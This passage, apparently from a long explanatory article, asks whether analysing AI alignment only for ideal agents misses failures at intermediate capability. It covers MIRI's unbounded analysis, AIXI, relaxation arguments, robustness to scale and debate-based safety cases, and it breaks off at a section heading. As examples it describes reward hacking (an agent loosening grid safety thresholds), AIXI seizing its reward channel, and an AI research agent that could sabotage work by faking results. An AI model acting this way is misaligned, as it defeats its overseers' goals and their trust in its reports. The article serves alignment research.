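# Does analysing alignment only in the limit of unlimited capability miss failures at intermediate capability?

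## What a result in the limit says, and what it leaves open

AI alignment is the study of how to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems do what their designers and users want. Much of its theory concerns ideal agents, which choose optimally and have unlimited computing power, full information or both. Any real system is a limited agent (often called a "bounded agent" in the literature), with finite computing power, information and training. Researchers still prove results about ideal agents, partly because the proofs are easier and partly because they expect AI systems to become more capable. Capability here means how well a system can achieve outcomes across tasks, and it includes knowledge and planning. They reason that if capability keeps growing, real systems will come to resemble ideal agents, and that any failures in the meantime come from a lack of ability that further progress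 will fix.

Analysing alignment only in the limit of unlimited capability could miss failures in the intermediate regime, the range of capability in which a system can do real harm but does not yet meet the conditions of a theorem about an ideal agent. Whether it does miss them is partly an empirical question. It also depends on what a result in the limit implies. Such a result is a statement proved for an ideal agent, or for what happens as resources grow without end. What it implies is a question of logic, and one can settle it before the empirical question.

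### Agents, policies and proxies

An agent is anything that receives observations and takes actions, and its policy is the rule that picks the actions. The remaining definitions follow *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026). An environment is a function ρ that gives the probability ρ(o | π) of each outcome o under each policy π. A reward function r assigns each outcome a number. The true reward r* represents the designer's real preferences. It is too complex for anyone to write down exactly, so the agent works with an approximation r̂, called the proxy. A policy is optimal for the proxy if it maximises expected proxy reward, Σ ρ(o | π) · r̂(o), where the sum runs over all outcomes.

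A policy that is optimal for the proxy reward r̂ can still be terrible by the true reward r*. Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid and earns proxy reward for keeping the number of outages low. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. The outage count falls and the proxy reward rises, but a catastrophic blackout becomes more likely. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent scores well on a proxy without doing what its designers meant the proxy to measure.

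### Three limits that often run together

The phrase "in the limit" covers at least three idealisations, and an agent can reach one of them without the others.

The first kind of limit that comes to mind is unlimited computing power. Claude Shannon's ideal chess program, which searches every legal continuation to the end of the game, needs it. So does AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a general learning agent, which repeatedly takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. No calculation is too long for AIXI, but it does not start out knowing what world it is in. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that one can imagine an agent in this framework with full knowledge of its environment, but AIXI is a model of optimisation under uncertainty. Even with unlimited computing power, an agent of this kind could do something disastrous early on because it didn't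 know some fact.

An agent can have full information and still be unable to work out all its consequences. A chess player knows the rules and sees the whole board, but no player can examine the whole tree of continuations. An agent may also have every relevant fact but too little time to use them. *Agent Design Space*, a section of an AI textbook, gives the example of an agent that needs ten minutes to work out what it should have done ten minutes earlier.

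Another limit is optimal play, where the agent's choices are the best available by its own objective. An ordinary laptop can achieve this in a game as small as noughts and crosses. For systems that learn, the matching assumption is that training has converged, so that more of it would no longer change the policy. Asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a training process meets a specification if it gets enough resources, rest on assumptions of this sort. Converged training doesn't always produce optimal play, because it can settle on a policy that is better than similar policies but not the best overall.

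"Slightly weaker than ideal" means something different for each idealisation. The main model of Marklund and colleagues combines full information with optimal choice, since the agent knows the true environment and picks the policy that maximises the proxy in it. They think of the result as the policy of "a very capable agent". Later they weaken the agent by penalising it for straying from a harmless baseline, but the formula for the weakened agent still contains the true environment, so the agent optimises the proxy less strongly but knows just as much. An agent that optimises as strongly as before but has a false picture of the world is also weaker than ideal, and their theorem about weakened agents does not cover it.

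*Unbounded analysis*, an article on method in alignment theory, uses "unbounded" only for programs that would need an unphysically large computer to run. Other assumptions often accompany that one: the agent knows its environment perfectly, or can simulate all of it; the environment waits while the agent computes its move; nothing passes between agent and environment except sensory input and motor output. The article calls models with these features "unrealistic" and treats the two kinds of idealisation as importantly distinct. More computing power brings a real system closer to an unbounded one, but it doesn't make the environment pause or move the computer out of the world that can damage it. So even a reader who is sure that capability will keep growing has no reason, from growth alone, to expect the unrealistic assumptions to come true.

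### The logical form

Let F(c) be the amount of failure at capability c. A typical result in the limit is that for every tolerance ε > 0 there is a capability level C such that F(c) < ε whenever c > C. The result need not give the value of C, and it does not restrict F(c) at or below C.

Some results are weaker still. A theorem about the ideal agent alone, which doesn't cover how limited agents approach it, is compatible with failures that persist right up to the ideal and vanish only there. Game-playing programs provide an example of a failure that studying the perfect player would not reveal. Such a program usually looks a fixed number of moves ahead, estimates how good the resulting positions are, and reasons backwards on the assumption that each side picks its best move. If the search reaches the end of the game, the program is sure to move correctly. But Nau (1980), in *Pathology on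 Game Trees*, proved that on infinitely many game trees, deeper search that stops short of the end makes the choice more and more random. All the moves increasingly receive the same value, and the program must then pick among them at random. If m of the moves at a decisive position are right and n are wrong, the program's chance of choosing a right one tends to m/(m + n) as the search deepens, which is the same as blind guessing.

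Nau added that chess and checkers do not appear to behave this way. However, Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau (2018), in *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search*, argue that every game which both players can potentially win should contain some positions where searching deeper makes the program's judgement worse. Suppose the program misjudges any single position with probability 0.1, and the player to move has two moves, both of which lose. If the program judges the position directly, it is wrong with probability 0.1. If it looks one move ahead, it is wrong whenever it mistakes either move for a win, which has probability 1 − 0.9², or 0.19. Where both moves win, looking ahead cuts the error to 0.01, which helps to explain why deeper search can still help overall. Zuckerman and colleagues also cite measurements that found the effect throughout the African game of Kalah, when each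 turn offers enough moves, but in only 5.5% to 9.2% of positions in chess endgame databases.

Any conclusion about capability levels below C needs a further premise. A rate of convergence would show how large C must be for a given ε. If F never rises as c grows (monotonicity), then its value at today's level is an upper bound on its value at every higher level. A third option is to prove a bound on how much worse an agent does when it falls short of the ideal by a given amount.

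A result in the limit does not guarantee any of these. In statistical classification, for example, some rules approach the lowest achievable error on every distribution of data as the number of examples grows. But Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi (1996) report in *Slow Rates of Convergence* that no rule does so at a specified rate for all distributions. Devroye and Lugosi (1995) give the exact form: for any rule, and any sequence of positive numbers that shrinks to zero, however slowly, and never exceeds the error rate of a coin toss, there is a distribution on which the rule's excess error is at least as large as the corresponding number at infinitely many sample sizes.

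Monotonicity can also fail. The nearest-neighbour rule copies the label of the most similar example it has seen, and on some distributions it does better with one example than with two. *A universally consistent learning rule with a universally monotone error* (2021) notes that similar counterexamples exist for other common rules, including ones that, unlike nearest-neighbour, always reach the lowest possible error in the limit. Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi had conjectured that no rule could reach the lowest error in the limit on every distribution and also never get worse with more data. The 2021 paper disproves this by constructing such a rule, but monotonicity still has to be designed in.

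*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) gives a bound on degradation in a setting closer to alignment. A user, Alice, talks to AI models before she acts. An early theorem relies on the strong assumption that a perfectly aligned model could lead her to exactly the best action. A later theorem replaces the ideal Alice with one who chooses partly at random, favouring the options she estimates to be better. Under a further condition on the available information, she still does nearly as well as possible. The theorem gives an explicit bound on her loss, which readers can calculate from the alignment error, the error in her estimates and the randomness of her choices.

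By contrast, *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) gives a result that covers only the limit. It describes an agent, BoMAI, that should have no use for power over the outside world. BoMAI runs in a sealed room with a human operator and maximises reward only within the current episode, which ends before the door opens. Its rewards for the episode are therefore final before its actions can affect anything outside. But the agent has to learn that this is its situation. It plans with whichever model of the world it finds most probable, and Cohen and colleagues call a model benign if, roughly, it does not make an episode's rewards depend on outside events that the agent's actions in that episode caused. Given an assumption about how much memory non-benign models need, they prove that, as the penalty for using memory becomes more severe,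 the probability tends to 1 that there is an episode after which the agent's model is always benign.

The theorem leaves open which episode that is. Cohen and colleagues make, in their words, "only" informal claims about the time before it. They expect the agent to learn early that an open door means no more reward, well before it has an accurate enough picture of the outside world to form elaborate plans there. This is a plausible guess about which of the two the agent learns first.

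### An invented harm curve

A made-up function shows how much can hang on that order. It is an illustration only, with no data behind it. Let the harm that an agent does at capability c be

H(c) = (1 − e^(−c)) · e^(−c/3).

The factor 1 − e^(−c) represents the agent's power, which is 0 when the agent can do nothing and rises towards 1 as c grows. The factor e^(−c/3) represents what the agent has not yet understood about its task, its situation or the people it serves, and it falls from 1 towards 0. An agent does serious harm only if it is able to change things and is still wrong about which changes to make. If understanding instead grows three times as fast as power, e^(−3c) replaces e^(−c/3).

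| Capability c | Harm when understanding lags, e^(−c/3) | Harm when understanding leads, e^(−3c) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.11 (peak) |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| 1.39 (ln 4) | 0.47 (peak) | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.19 | below 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.04 | below 0.001 |

Both columns satisfy the same result in the limit, because harm eventually falls below any tolerance in both. For a tolerance of 0.01, the level C is about 13.8 when understanding lags and about 1.4 when it leads. If the factor for missing understanding is e^(−kc), the peak height is k^k / (1 + k)^(1 + k). This is 0.25 when k = 1 and about 0.72 when k = 0.1, and it approaches 1 as k approaches 0, while the limit stays at zero for every positive k. The limit therefore puts no ceiling on the peak. So the dispute over results in the limit is partly about how fast systems come to understand what people want compared with how fast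 they gain the means to act.

This is partly because the curve assumes that capability lies on a single scale and that harm comes from missing understanding, which more capability supplies. If the agent has the wrong objective, extra understanding may only help it pursue that objective. Marklund and colleagues study this situation and find nearly the reverse of the curve. Under their conditions, random behaviour is safe and a sufficiently capable agent brings about catastrophe, but for some proxies an agent under the right amount of constraint does better than either. They call this result Goldilocks' Law. A result that shows catastrophe in the limit therefore tells us as little about intermediate capability as one that shows safety. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) allow an AI's bias to rise with capability, fall with it or change direction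 along the way, so even an aligned and very powerful system could have had a badly biased predecessor of intermediate capability.

### Robustness to scale

*Robustness to Scale* (Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes three properties that one might want from a safety proposal. Robustness to scaling up means that the proposal does not depend on the AI being weak. One can check this by asking what would happen if the AI actually maximised what it optimises for. Robustness to scaling down means that the proposal does not depend on the AI being strong. Garrabrant doubts that a system can keep working when its abilities shrink, and asks instead that it fail gracefully. Robustness to relative scale means that the proposal does not depend on one part of the system matching another in strength. If one component suggests plans and another checks them for problems, a suggester that becomes stronger than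 the checker may find plans that exploit the checker's weaknesses.

Garrabrant's example for scaling down is an AI that predicts humans and takes only actions the predicted humans would approve of. The scheme does what its designer hoped if the predictions are perfect, but a weaker version gets people somewhat wrong. If the system stacks many predicted humans together, the errors may multiply, and it can end up optimising for what looks like a random goal, which is worse than being clumsy. Garrabrant takes such versions seriously because they will probably exist. Capabilities may grow quickly, and partially scaled-up systems will be created along the way.

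In the comments a reader who writes as adamShimi boiled scaling up and scaling down into two questions. Does the proposal break in the limit of optimality? Does it work only in the limit of optimality? Analysis of ideal agents is the natural tool for answering whether a proposal breaks there. A proposal that works only there can pass that analysis without a flaw. (adamShimi was less convinced that relative scale is as fundamental, on the grounds that components which go through the same kind of training will usually end up similar in strength.)

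For some years adamShimi saw little value in the question about scaling down, because it seemed to criticise people who had solutions that worked in the limit, when nobody had anything close to one. *Robustness to Scaling Down*, a later post, records a change of mind. The question applies to any argument that a technique would suffice if researchers carried it out perfectly. For example, some argue that alignment reduces to interpretability, the effort to read what a model computes internally, because researchers who could read everything could catch every problem before it caused harm. If they can read only most of it, the argument fails, because the part they cannot read may be the part that matters. A commenter objected that the flaw here is in the alignment technique rather than the AI, and adamShimi granted the difference. In Garrabrant's example, a flaw in the AI is also a flaw in the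 technique, because the AI itself does the work of finding out what humans approve of.

One commenter on *Robustness to Scale* saw little cause for concern about scaling down as long as tests can verify that the relevant component is well above the capability at which the whole system would fail. Another was warier, arguing that properties of complex systems that look independent of scale mostly hold over only some orders of magnitude. The testing argument is fair if someone can identify the critical level and measure a component against it. A proof that such a level exists, without giving its value, does not help with either task.

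## The case for starting from unlimited computing power

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares did the most to establish the study of ideal agents in AI alignment, working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000. They never expected anyone to run such an agent. They used unbounded analysis, the study of what a program would do on a computer too large to physically exist, to find out which parts of the alignment problem they did not yet understand. They held that someone who cannot say how to solve a problem with unlimited computing power is not ready to solve it with less.

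### Poe, Shannon and Deep Blue

Their favourite example is chess. In 1836 the American writer Edgar Allan Poe argued that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton, was a hoax with a man hidden inside. He was right about the man, but he also argued that no machine could play chess. He reasoned that gears could carry out the steps in Charles Babbage's calculating engine because each step follows necessarily from the one before. In chess, the position doesn't determine the player's move or the opponent's reply, so Poe concluded that only a mind could be choosing the moves.

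Poe lacked the idea of a search tree. Claude Shannon supplied it in 1950 with his ideal chess program, which follows every line of play to its end and works backwards from the results. The tree is finite, because a game counts as a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, but no real computer could search all of it. Shannon therefore also described a weaker program that searches part of the tree and scores the positions it reaches, for instance by counting pieces. It took another 47 years, and new ideas such as alpha-beta pruning (skipping branches that cannot affect the choice of move), before the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

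Yudkowsky's essay *Unbounded analysis* concedes that a working program can come decades after a solution in principle. But Edgar Allan Poe, who argued in 1836 that no machine could play chess, would not have known what to program even if someone had handed him a modern laptop. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) add in MIRI's research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, that it would be hard to justify confidence in any chess shortcut before understanding search trees and backtracking. Counting pieces, for example, makes sense as an approximation of the value that a full search would compute, and judging how good it is requires knowing what that value is.

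Chess is a kind example, though, because its rules state exactly what counts as winning. Alignment researchers do not have that advantage.

### A computer the size of Jupiter

In *MIRI's Approach* (2015), Soares, posting as So8res, imagines a computer the size of Jupiter with access to the internet, robotic factories and laboratories. Its only goal is to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible, defined as carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms. It may get the carbon by any means. Soares asks what program the computer should run.

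For some tasks a computer that large would be enough. Suppose an indestructible box displays a picture, asks questions about it and scores the answers. The program can treat every computer program, up to some length, as a hypothesis about how the box works. It discards the hypotheses that contradict what the box has done so far and gives more weight to the simpler ones that remain. It picks the answers that these hypotheses predict will score best. Without the cap on length, this is essentially AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal learning agent. In the usual version, a hypothesis that takes ℓ bits to write down gets weight 2^(−ℓ), so one that is ten bits shorter counts 1,024 times as much.

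The method runs each hypothesis and uses only the score it predicts, without examining how the hypothesis works, so the box has to be indestructible. If the box could break, the plan with the best predicted score would very likely be to open it and make it output the top score forever. Yudkowsky regards AIXI as a watershed in alignment theory partly because it let critics point to this problem in a completely specified agent. They pointed out that AIXI would try to seize control of its own reward channel, and nobody could reply that Hutter had meant something else. Soares and Fallenstein raise the same problem with a measure of intelligence that Hutter and Shane Legg built on this framework. The agents that score highest on it are likely to be ones that take control of what they observe.

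A program meant to produce diamond receives no score for doing so, so it must find the carbon atoms in its own model of the world and estimate how much diamond each plan would produce. AIXI's hypotheses are opaque programs in which nothing is labelled as an atom. Even if a programmer could label the atoms, the label would still have to apply correctly after the system discovered that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons. Soares and Fallenstein use the term "ontology identification" for the task of finding the things in a model of the world that a goal refers to. In 2015 Soares knew of no way to do this even by brute force, so a shortage of computing power could not be the obstacle.

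Soares divided open problems in AI by whether researchers could solve them with unlimited computing power. He saw most of the field as working on problems that researchers can solve in principle and need to make practical. MIRI concentrated on problems that nobody could solve even by brute force. It chose those that mathematicians could make progress on, that ordinary AI research was unlikely to solve anyway, and that would be unsafe to leave to an AI.

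Soares cites a 2002 experiment by Bird and Layzell to explain why testing is not enough. They used a genetic algorithm, which improves designs by mutation and selection, to produce an oscillating circuit. One design used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer, without the capacitors that a human engineer would rely on. They would never have seen this if they had run the search on a virtual board with only the features that seemed relevant. Soares infers that much more powerful searches will be even harder to test. That is reasonable, but even the weak search in his example found something its designers did not foresee.

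### The relaxation argument

*Infinite Data/Compute Arguments in Alignment* (John Wentworth, posting as johnswentworth, 2020) compares the method to planning a drive from New York to Los Angeles. The driver thinks about roads and ignores petrol stations, because those are everywhere. In an electric car, charging stations might determine the route. Computing power and data are becoming plentiful, so Wentworth treats them like petrol stations and plans around whatever would still be hard with unlimited amounts of both. He also treats predictive power as plentiful, because researchers basically know how to make the best possible predictions given enough computing power and data.

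In a reply to a comment, he describes this as problem relaxation, which means dropping a constraint, solving the easier problem and using the answer to guide work on the original. Let P be the real problem of writing a program that meets a safety requirement S within a computing budget b. Let P* be the same problem without the budget. The argument is as follows.

1. A program that solves P meets S. P* asks for nothing else, so the program also solves P*.
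2. P* therefore cannot be harder than P, and if P* has no solution, neither does P.
3. Anyone who knew a solution to P would also know one to P*. If nobody knows how to solve P*, nobody knows how to solve P.
4. Extra computing power alone will not help, because P* already allows any amount of it.

The argument is valid, and it gives researchers a way to find hard problems without building anything. But a problem may remain unsolved because few people have tried it, rather than because it is hard. Wentworth only calls an unsolved problem a good candidate for a hard one.

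The inclusion in the first step holds in only one direction. A solution to P* may need far more computing power than b, and an approximation that fits within b is a different program. The argument doesn't show that the approximation meets S. In Nau's game trees, for example, searching to the end gives perfect play, but searching deeper without reaching the end can make play worse.

The method also misses problems that unlimited resources would remove. Suppose an AI misjudges what people want because it has seen too little data or has no time to think. This problem doesn't arise in P*, so it counts as easy in Wentworth's sorting. It may be easy in the sense that more data and computing power will eventually solve it, but the AI can do damage in the meantime. The sorting is a sensible guide to what researchers should work on first, but an incomplete list of what can go wrong at intermediate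 capability.

In a comment on Wentworth's post, Donald Hobson gives a reason to think the limit is useful for practical design. He expects most efficient and comprehensible finite algorithms to tend towards some tidy behaviour in the limit, and the infinite algorithm is often easier to find. For instance, brute-force search is simpler than the method that trains neural networks. If he is right, the infinite algorithm is a good place to start looking for a finite one, though designers would still have to check separately that the finite one is safe.

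Step 1 must lift the budget for the designer's program alone. If the rest of the world gets unlimited computing power too, S may become harder to meet. AIXI can learn about any environment whose probabilities a program can approximate ever more closely from below, but AIXI itself is not computable even in that weak sense. So if the environment contains a second AIXI, the true environment is not among the hypotheses that the first one considers, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out, and theorems that assume it is no longer apply. Yudkowsky describes AIXI as working well in a setting where the agent has unlimited computing power and the environment does not.

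### The omnipotence test

The omnipotence test, a related idea from the same school, is to ask whether an AI's code would lead to disaster if the AI suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome simply by choosing it. If it would, the designers have written a program that is, in a sense, trying to hurt them and is held back only by ignorance or weakness. Under the test, this counts as a bug, however unlikely the sudden gain in power may be.

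An analogy with NASA supports this approach. If its engineers found that an alignment of four planets would crash their software and blow up a rocket's engines, they would be concerned even if no such alignment was due for a century. They would conclude that the software mishandles some general case, of which the alignment is one instance. Likewise, a plan in which programmers watch for unexpected gains in capability and press a pause button relies on no gain happening too fast for them to respond. A design that meets the test would have the AI detect the gain itself and pause until someone approved its use of the new ability.

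Wentworth's relaxation can only enlarge the set of acceptable programs, because it removes a constraint on the designer. The omnipotence test can only shrink that set, because a program must be safe at ordinary levels of power and also remain safe, or fail safely, if its power jumps. The test therefore doesn't justify ignoring weak agents. Its advocates also want measures that depend on the AI's actual limits, such as a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals from the hardware, but only as a second line of defence.

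Still, a designer who runs the thought experiment is examining an AI that makes no factual mistakes. Garrabrant describes an AI that acts only in ways it predicts humans would approve of. This AI looks fine in the thought experiment, but slightly wrong predictions would make it dangerous. The requirement covers that case, but imagining an omniscient AI will not reveal the danger. The designer also has to imagine the AI knowing less, which is the point of asking for robustness to scaling down.

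### Where the method can go wrong by its own lights

According to Yudkowsky, one way unbounded analysis can fail is by simplifying away what made the problem confusing. His example is an AI that builds a successor and wants it to keep the same goals. With unlimited computing power, the first AI can easily solve this by simulating the second exactly, seeing everything it would do, and approving it if the results are good. But exact simulation requires the first AI to be larger than the second. Every generation would then be weaker than the last, whereas the interesting case is an AI that builds something smarter than itself.

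Yudkowsky's remedy is to state what the simplification removed and add it back as a requirement. The first AI must approve its successor by general reasoning, without knowing exactly what the successor will do. This led MIRI to a new model in which agents search without limit for logical proofs about how their successors would affect the world. The model was still very unrealistic, but nobody knew how to make it work even with unlimited proof search. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that the model included the real difficulty again. He grants that some of the trouble might come from using logic and might disappear for agents that reason with probabilities. Researchers worked on the problem for about nine years, entirely on paper.

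In this example, assuming unlimited computing power hid a problem that every limited agent has, which is how to reason about something too big to simulate. The method's leading advocate could notice and correct for this because he already knew what he wanted to explain. His warning sign was that the paper was too easy to write, which is a matter of taste. The analysis would still miss any limitation that nobody thought to put back.

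The other pitfall is to represent the difficulty with a symbol without saying how to compute it. AIXI sits outside its environment, connected to it only by what it observes and does. An agent in the real world could alter or damage itself, for example by taking drugs or dropping an anvil on its own head. A theorist might handle this by adding a term to the agent's calculation for "all effects of my actions on my own hardware". But nobody has said how to compute that term, so although the formula looks complete, it can no longer be written as a program, even for an infinite computer. *Embedded Agency*, a later MIRI survey, addresses this difficulty, explaining that a real agent needs a model of the world that fits inside the world and has to reason about itself as a physical part of it.

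The programme also covered limited agents, since Soares and Fallenstein's agenda includes a theory of reasoning with limited powers of deduction. They say designers need to understand both what problem a system is meant to solve and why a practical system should be expected to solve it, but that the second has to wait until practical systems exist. They openly put off the step from the ideal to the approximation because they believed there would be time for it later.

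### Does the limit point to the wrong problems?

John Maxwell objected to Wentworth that some failures appear only in the limit, and gave the "malign universal prior" as an example. Solomonoff induction, the prediction method inside AIXI, considers every computable hypothesis. Some of these hypotheses may contain intelligent beings who work out that someone is using their world to make predictions, and who distort the predictions for their own ends. Existing algorithms show no sign of this. Maxwell thought the crux was whether scaling up any algorithm leads to such a problem, or whether it is a quirk of one particular infinite algorithm.

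Wentworth agreed that a problem is not necessarily hard just because one algorithm with unlimited computing power runs into it. Assuming unlimited computing power allows the designer to use Solomonoff induction but does not require it, so if avoiding it solves the problem, the problem is easy with unlimited resources too. This answers Maxwell's point about the logic, but it also means that the method in Wentworth's original post needs a further step. The post recommends asking what would go wrong if an AI modelled the world by Solomonoff induction or by updating beliefs about low-level physics. Those are particular algorithms, so a failure found this way only suggests that a problem is hard until someone has looked for another unlimited algorithm that avoids it.

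jacob_cannell, a commenter on *MIRI's Approach*, went further and suggested that unlimited computing power could make the problem harder. He reasoned that a system with that much power would extrapolate its model of the world far into the future, where there are so many possibilities that defining what is valuable across all of them is almost impossible. He proposed starting with a small model and letting the model and the values grow together, roughly as they do in children. Soares replied that with spare computing power "you can always just... not use it". That is correct by the relaxation argument, and jacob_cannell clarified that he had meant the difficulty of finding the right algorithm.

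Kaj_Sotala, another commenter, made that objection more precise, arguing that assuming extra computing power may draw researchers' attention to the wrong place even if it makes the problem no harder. AIXI can run a single model of the world at the lowest level, so the diamond problem becomes what to do when the true model has no carbon atoms in it. A limited system would keep several models at different levels of detail and switch between them as needed, so its problem is keeping the right arrangement of particles in the detailed model linked to "carbon atom" in the coarser one. Kaj_Sotala expected AI researchers to solve this through experiments anyway, because any generally capable system would need it. If so, assuming a Jupiter-sized computer made a routine engineering problem look like a foundational one. This is a serious objection to the method as a guide to research, and the relaxation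 argument does not answer it, since a valid proof that a problem is hard in one formulation is little evidence about whether designers need to solve it in that formulation.

Soares doubted that accumulating approximations would bring progress. The expert systems of the 1970s relied on ad hoc rules, and their builders could have said that exact solutions were impossible and theory hopeless. Judea Pearl and others then developed probabilistic graphical models, which represent how uncertain facts depend on one another, and these replaced a whole class of such rules. Soares thought AI still lacked other tools of this kind. As jacob_cannell remembered it, though, graphical models displaced expert systems in only a few areas, such as medical diagnosis, and neural networks eventually replaced them nearly everywhere.

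### Dewey's assessment

Daniel Dewey assessed MIRI's agent-design research in 2017, when he led work on technical AI safety at the Open Philanthropy Project, a foundation that had given MIRI a grant. He agreed that AIXI and similar theories do not adequately explain how an AI should reason, and that some design mistakes could be catastrophic. But he gave only about a 20% chance that this research would significantly help people build aligned AI if it matured while little other alignment work was done. He lowered his estimate to about 10% after allowing for that other work.

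Much of Dewey's doubt was about whether results for ideal systems would help with real ones. He knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms for how an AI should reason had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in a working system. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, but he counted this as a weaker kind of usefulness. Developers would have to apply MIRI's results through approximations, which he thought might lose most of the properties that made the ideal attractive. He said he had gathered no evidence for this, so it is a worry about the gap in the relaxation argument, not a demonstration that approximations fail.

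He thought it more promising to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. He relied on the researcher Paul Christiano's argument that an AI needs only the vaguest understanding of people to know that they do not want it to kill them. On this view, a wide range of interpretations close to the right one are good enough, because a system with any of them will ask before acting and can be corrected. Garrabrant's worry about slightly wrong predictions of humans is nearly the opposite. The two views differ on how much harm a small error does, and a theory of a system with perfect predictions cannot settle that.

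Soares replied that basic theory is often useful indirectly, much as probability theory helps people who will never build a perfect reasoner. He thought a seriously flawed design for a general AI would most likely not work. Another likely outcome was that it would be misaligned in ways obvious enough for its developers to see that they should not deploy it. He feared catastrophe but did not expect most flaws to cause it. Dewey also expected some informative failures to come early, but he warned that others might appear only in very capable systems. He still favoured funding enough of MIRI's work to find out whether he was wrong.

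### What became of the programme

According to MIRI (2024), the institute made agent foundations its focus in 2013 and turned in 2017 to research that relied more on engineering. By the end of 2020 its leaders judged that the 2017 effort had largely failed. That verdict did not cover the earlier theory, though people sometimes apply it there. The theorists stayed until June 2024, when MIRI (2024) announced that the Agent Foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave to work independently. AI had advanced quickly, and Yudkowsky and Soares had become pessimistic that such work would produce significant results in time. MIRI now prioritizes policy and public communication.

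In the discussion of MIRI (2025)'s appeal for donations, one MIRI employee, giving a personal view, called the team "a slam dunk at the time" and credited it with ideas that have become basic to how AI researchers talk about agency. The same discussion includes the observation that developers now grow AI systems, whereas MIRI had once imagined crafting them. Dewey had thought MIRI's research especially unlikely to apply if advanced AI came soon, because such AI would be more likely to resemble the machine learning of his day. The missing link between ideal and approximation is also harder to supply when a system is grown, because nobody designs the approximation step by step.

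The decision to part ways was about time and does not weaken the relaxation argument. The plan had been to understand the ideal first and the practical system afterwards, but capable systems arrived before the first stage was finished. Work on that stage continues on a small scale. Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2025), in *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU*, invited applications for a five-day conference of about 35 people in March 2026, the third in its series. Hutter has also returned to the limits of his ideal agent, AIXI. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) set out to turn the familiar complaints about AIXI as a part of its own world into theorems. They used a variant that predicts its own actions as well as its observations.

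## The case for guarantees that hold once training has converged

Yudkowsky and Soares studied ideal agents to find out what nobody yet understood. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, wants to use a result in the limit more directly, to prove that a particular way of training AI systems makes them honest. Its alignment team's 2025 research agenda proposes using asymptotic guarantees for this. The resources these guarantees assume include training time, neural network capacity and the quality of the human data.

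UK AISI sees these guarantees as a middle course between testing current models, which may give evidence too weak to show that future models are safe, and formally verifying that a whole system always meets its specification, which may be too hard. For an asymptotic guarantee, researchers prove that any system that plays its training game well enough has the property they want, then look for evidence that their own system plays it that well. UK AISI admits that it is far from being able to do this for a real system. It expects to combine any such proof with evidence from a model's behaviour and internal workings.

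### Four claims about a debating AI

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what the full argument would look like. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a given setting. Theirs is about an AI agent that does AI research for the company that built it and could sabotage that research, for instance by faking results. The agent works in an offline data centre for about 12 hours, replacing one or two weeks of human work, and sends out something like a research paper. The operators then reset the data centre. The company trains the agent through debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a human judge (or a model that imitates one) picks the winner, which earns the reward.

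The developer has to defend four claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game, in which neither debater could gain much by switching to any other policy.
2. In any approximate global equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate below ε, a somewhat larger fraction.
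4. A system with error rate ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

Only claim 2 is a result in the limit. Unlike many such results, it allows for approximate equilibria, so it also covers systems that fall slightly short of ideal play. Claim 1 is about the path to the limit, and claim 3 is about staying near it when the agent meets new kinds of questions. Claim 4 is about the harm the remaining errors can do, and it depends on the security of the data centre as well as on the agent.

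### Debate between players with unlimited computing power

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game in which two agents take turns making short statements about a question, and a human judges which of them gave the most true and useful information. Irving and his colleagues hoped that people could judge debates about questions too hard for them to judge directly. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI that writes a large change to a piece of software. A second AI claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first traces through the function step by step, and the second disputes a single step, which calls a library. They end up disagreeing only about which version of the library the company runs, and the judge can check that without reading the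 rest of the code.

A debate of this kind follows one path through a huge tree of possible arguments and counterarguments. Buhl and colleagues compare it to a game of Go, which visits very few of the possible positions but still provides evidence about who is the better player, because strong players have already considered the branches they avoid.

The 2018 theorem uses complexity theory, which sorts questions by the resources needed to answer them. The judge is limited to polynomial time, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. As *AI safety via debate* explains, without debate the judge can handle only questions in the class NP, where a right answer comes with a short proof that the judge can check. With optimal play on both sides, debate lets the same judge answer any question in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount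 of memory, however long it runs. Most researchers believe PSPACE is far larger than NP.

The proof relies on the two debaters taking turns. For any question in PSPACE, an answer is right exactly when there is an opening statement such that, whatever the opponent replies, there is a further statement, and so on, until the judge accepts. So the debater with the right answer has a winning strategy. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, report a later extension to the larger class NEXP. It adds cross-examination, in which a debater can question a saved copy of the opponent that does not know which part of the argument the debate went on to explore. This makes it hard for a dishonest debater to change the meaning of an earlier statement.

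Both theorems assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power. A winning strategy exists, but finding its next move may take an astronomically long search.

### Obfuscated arguments

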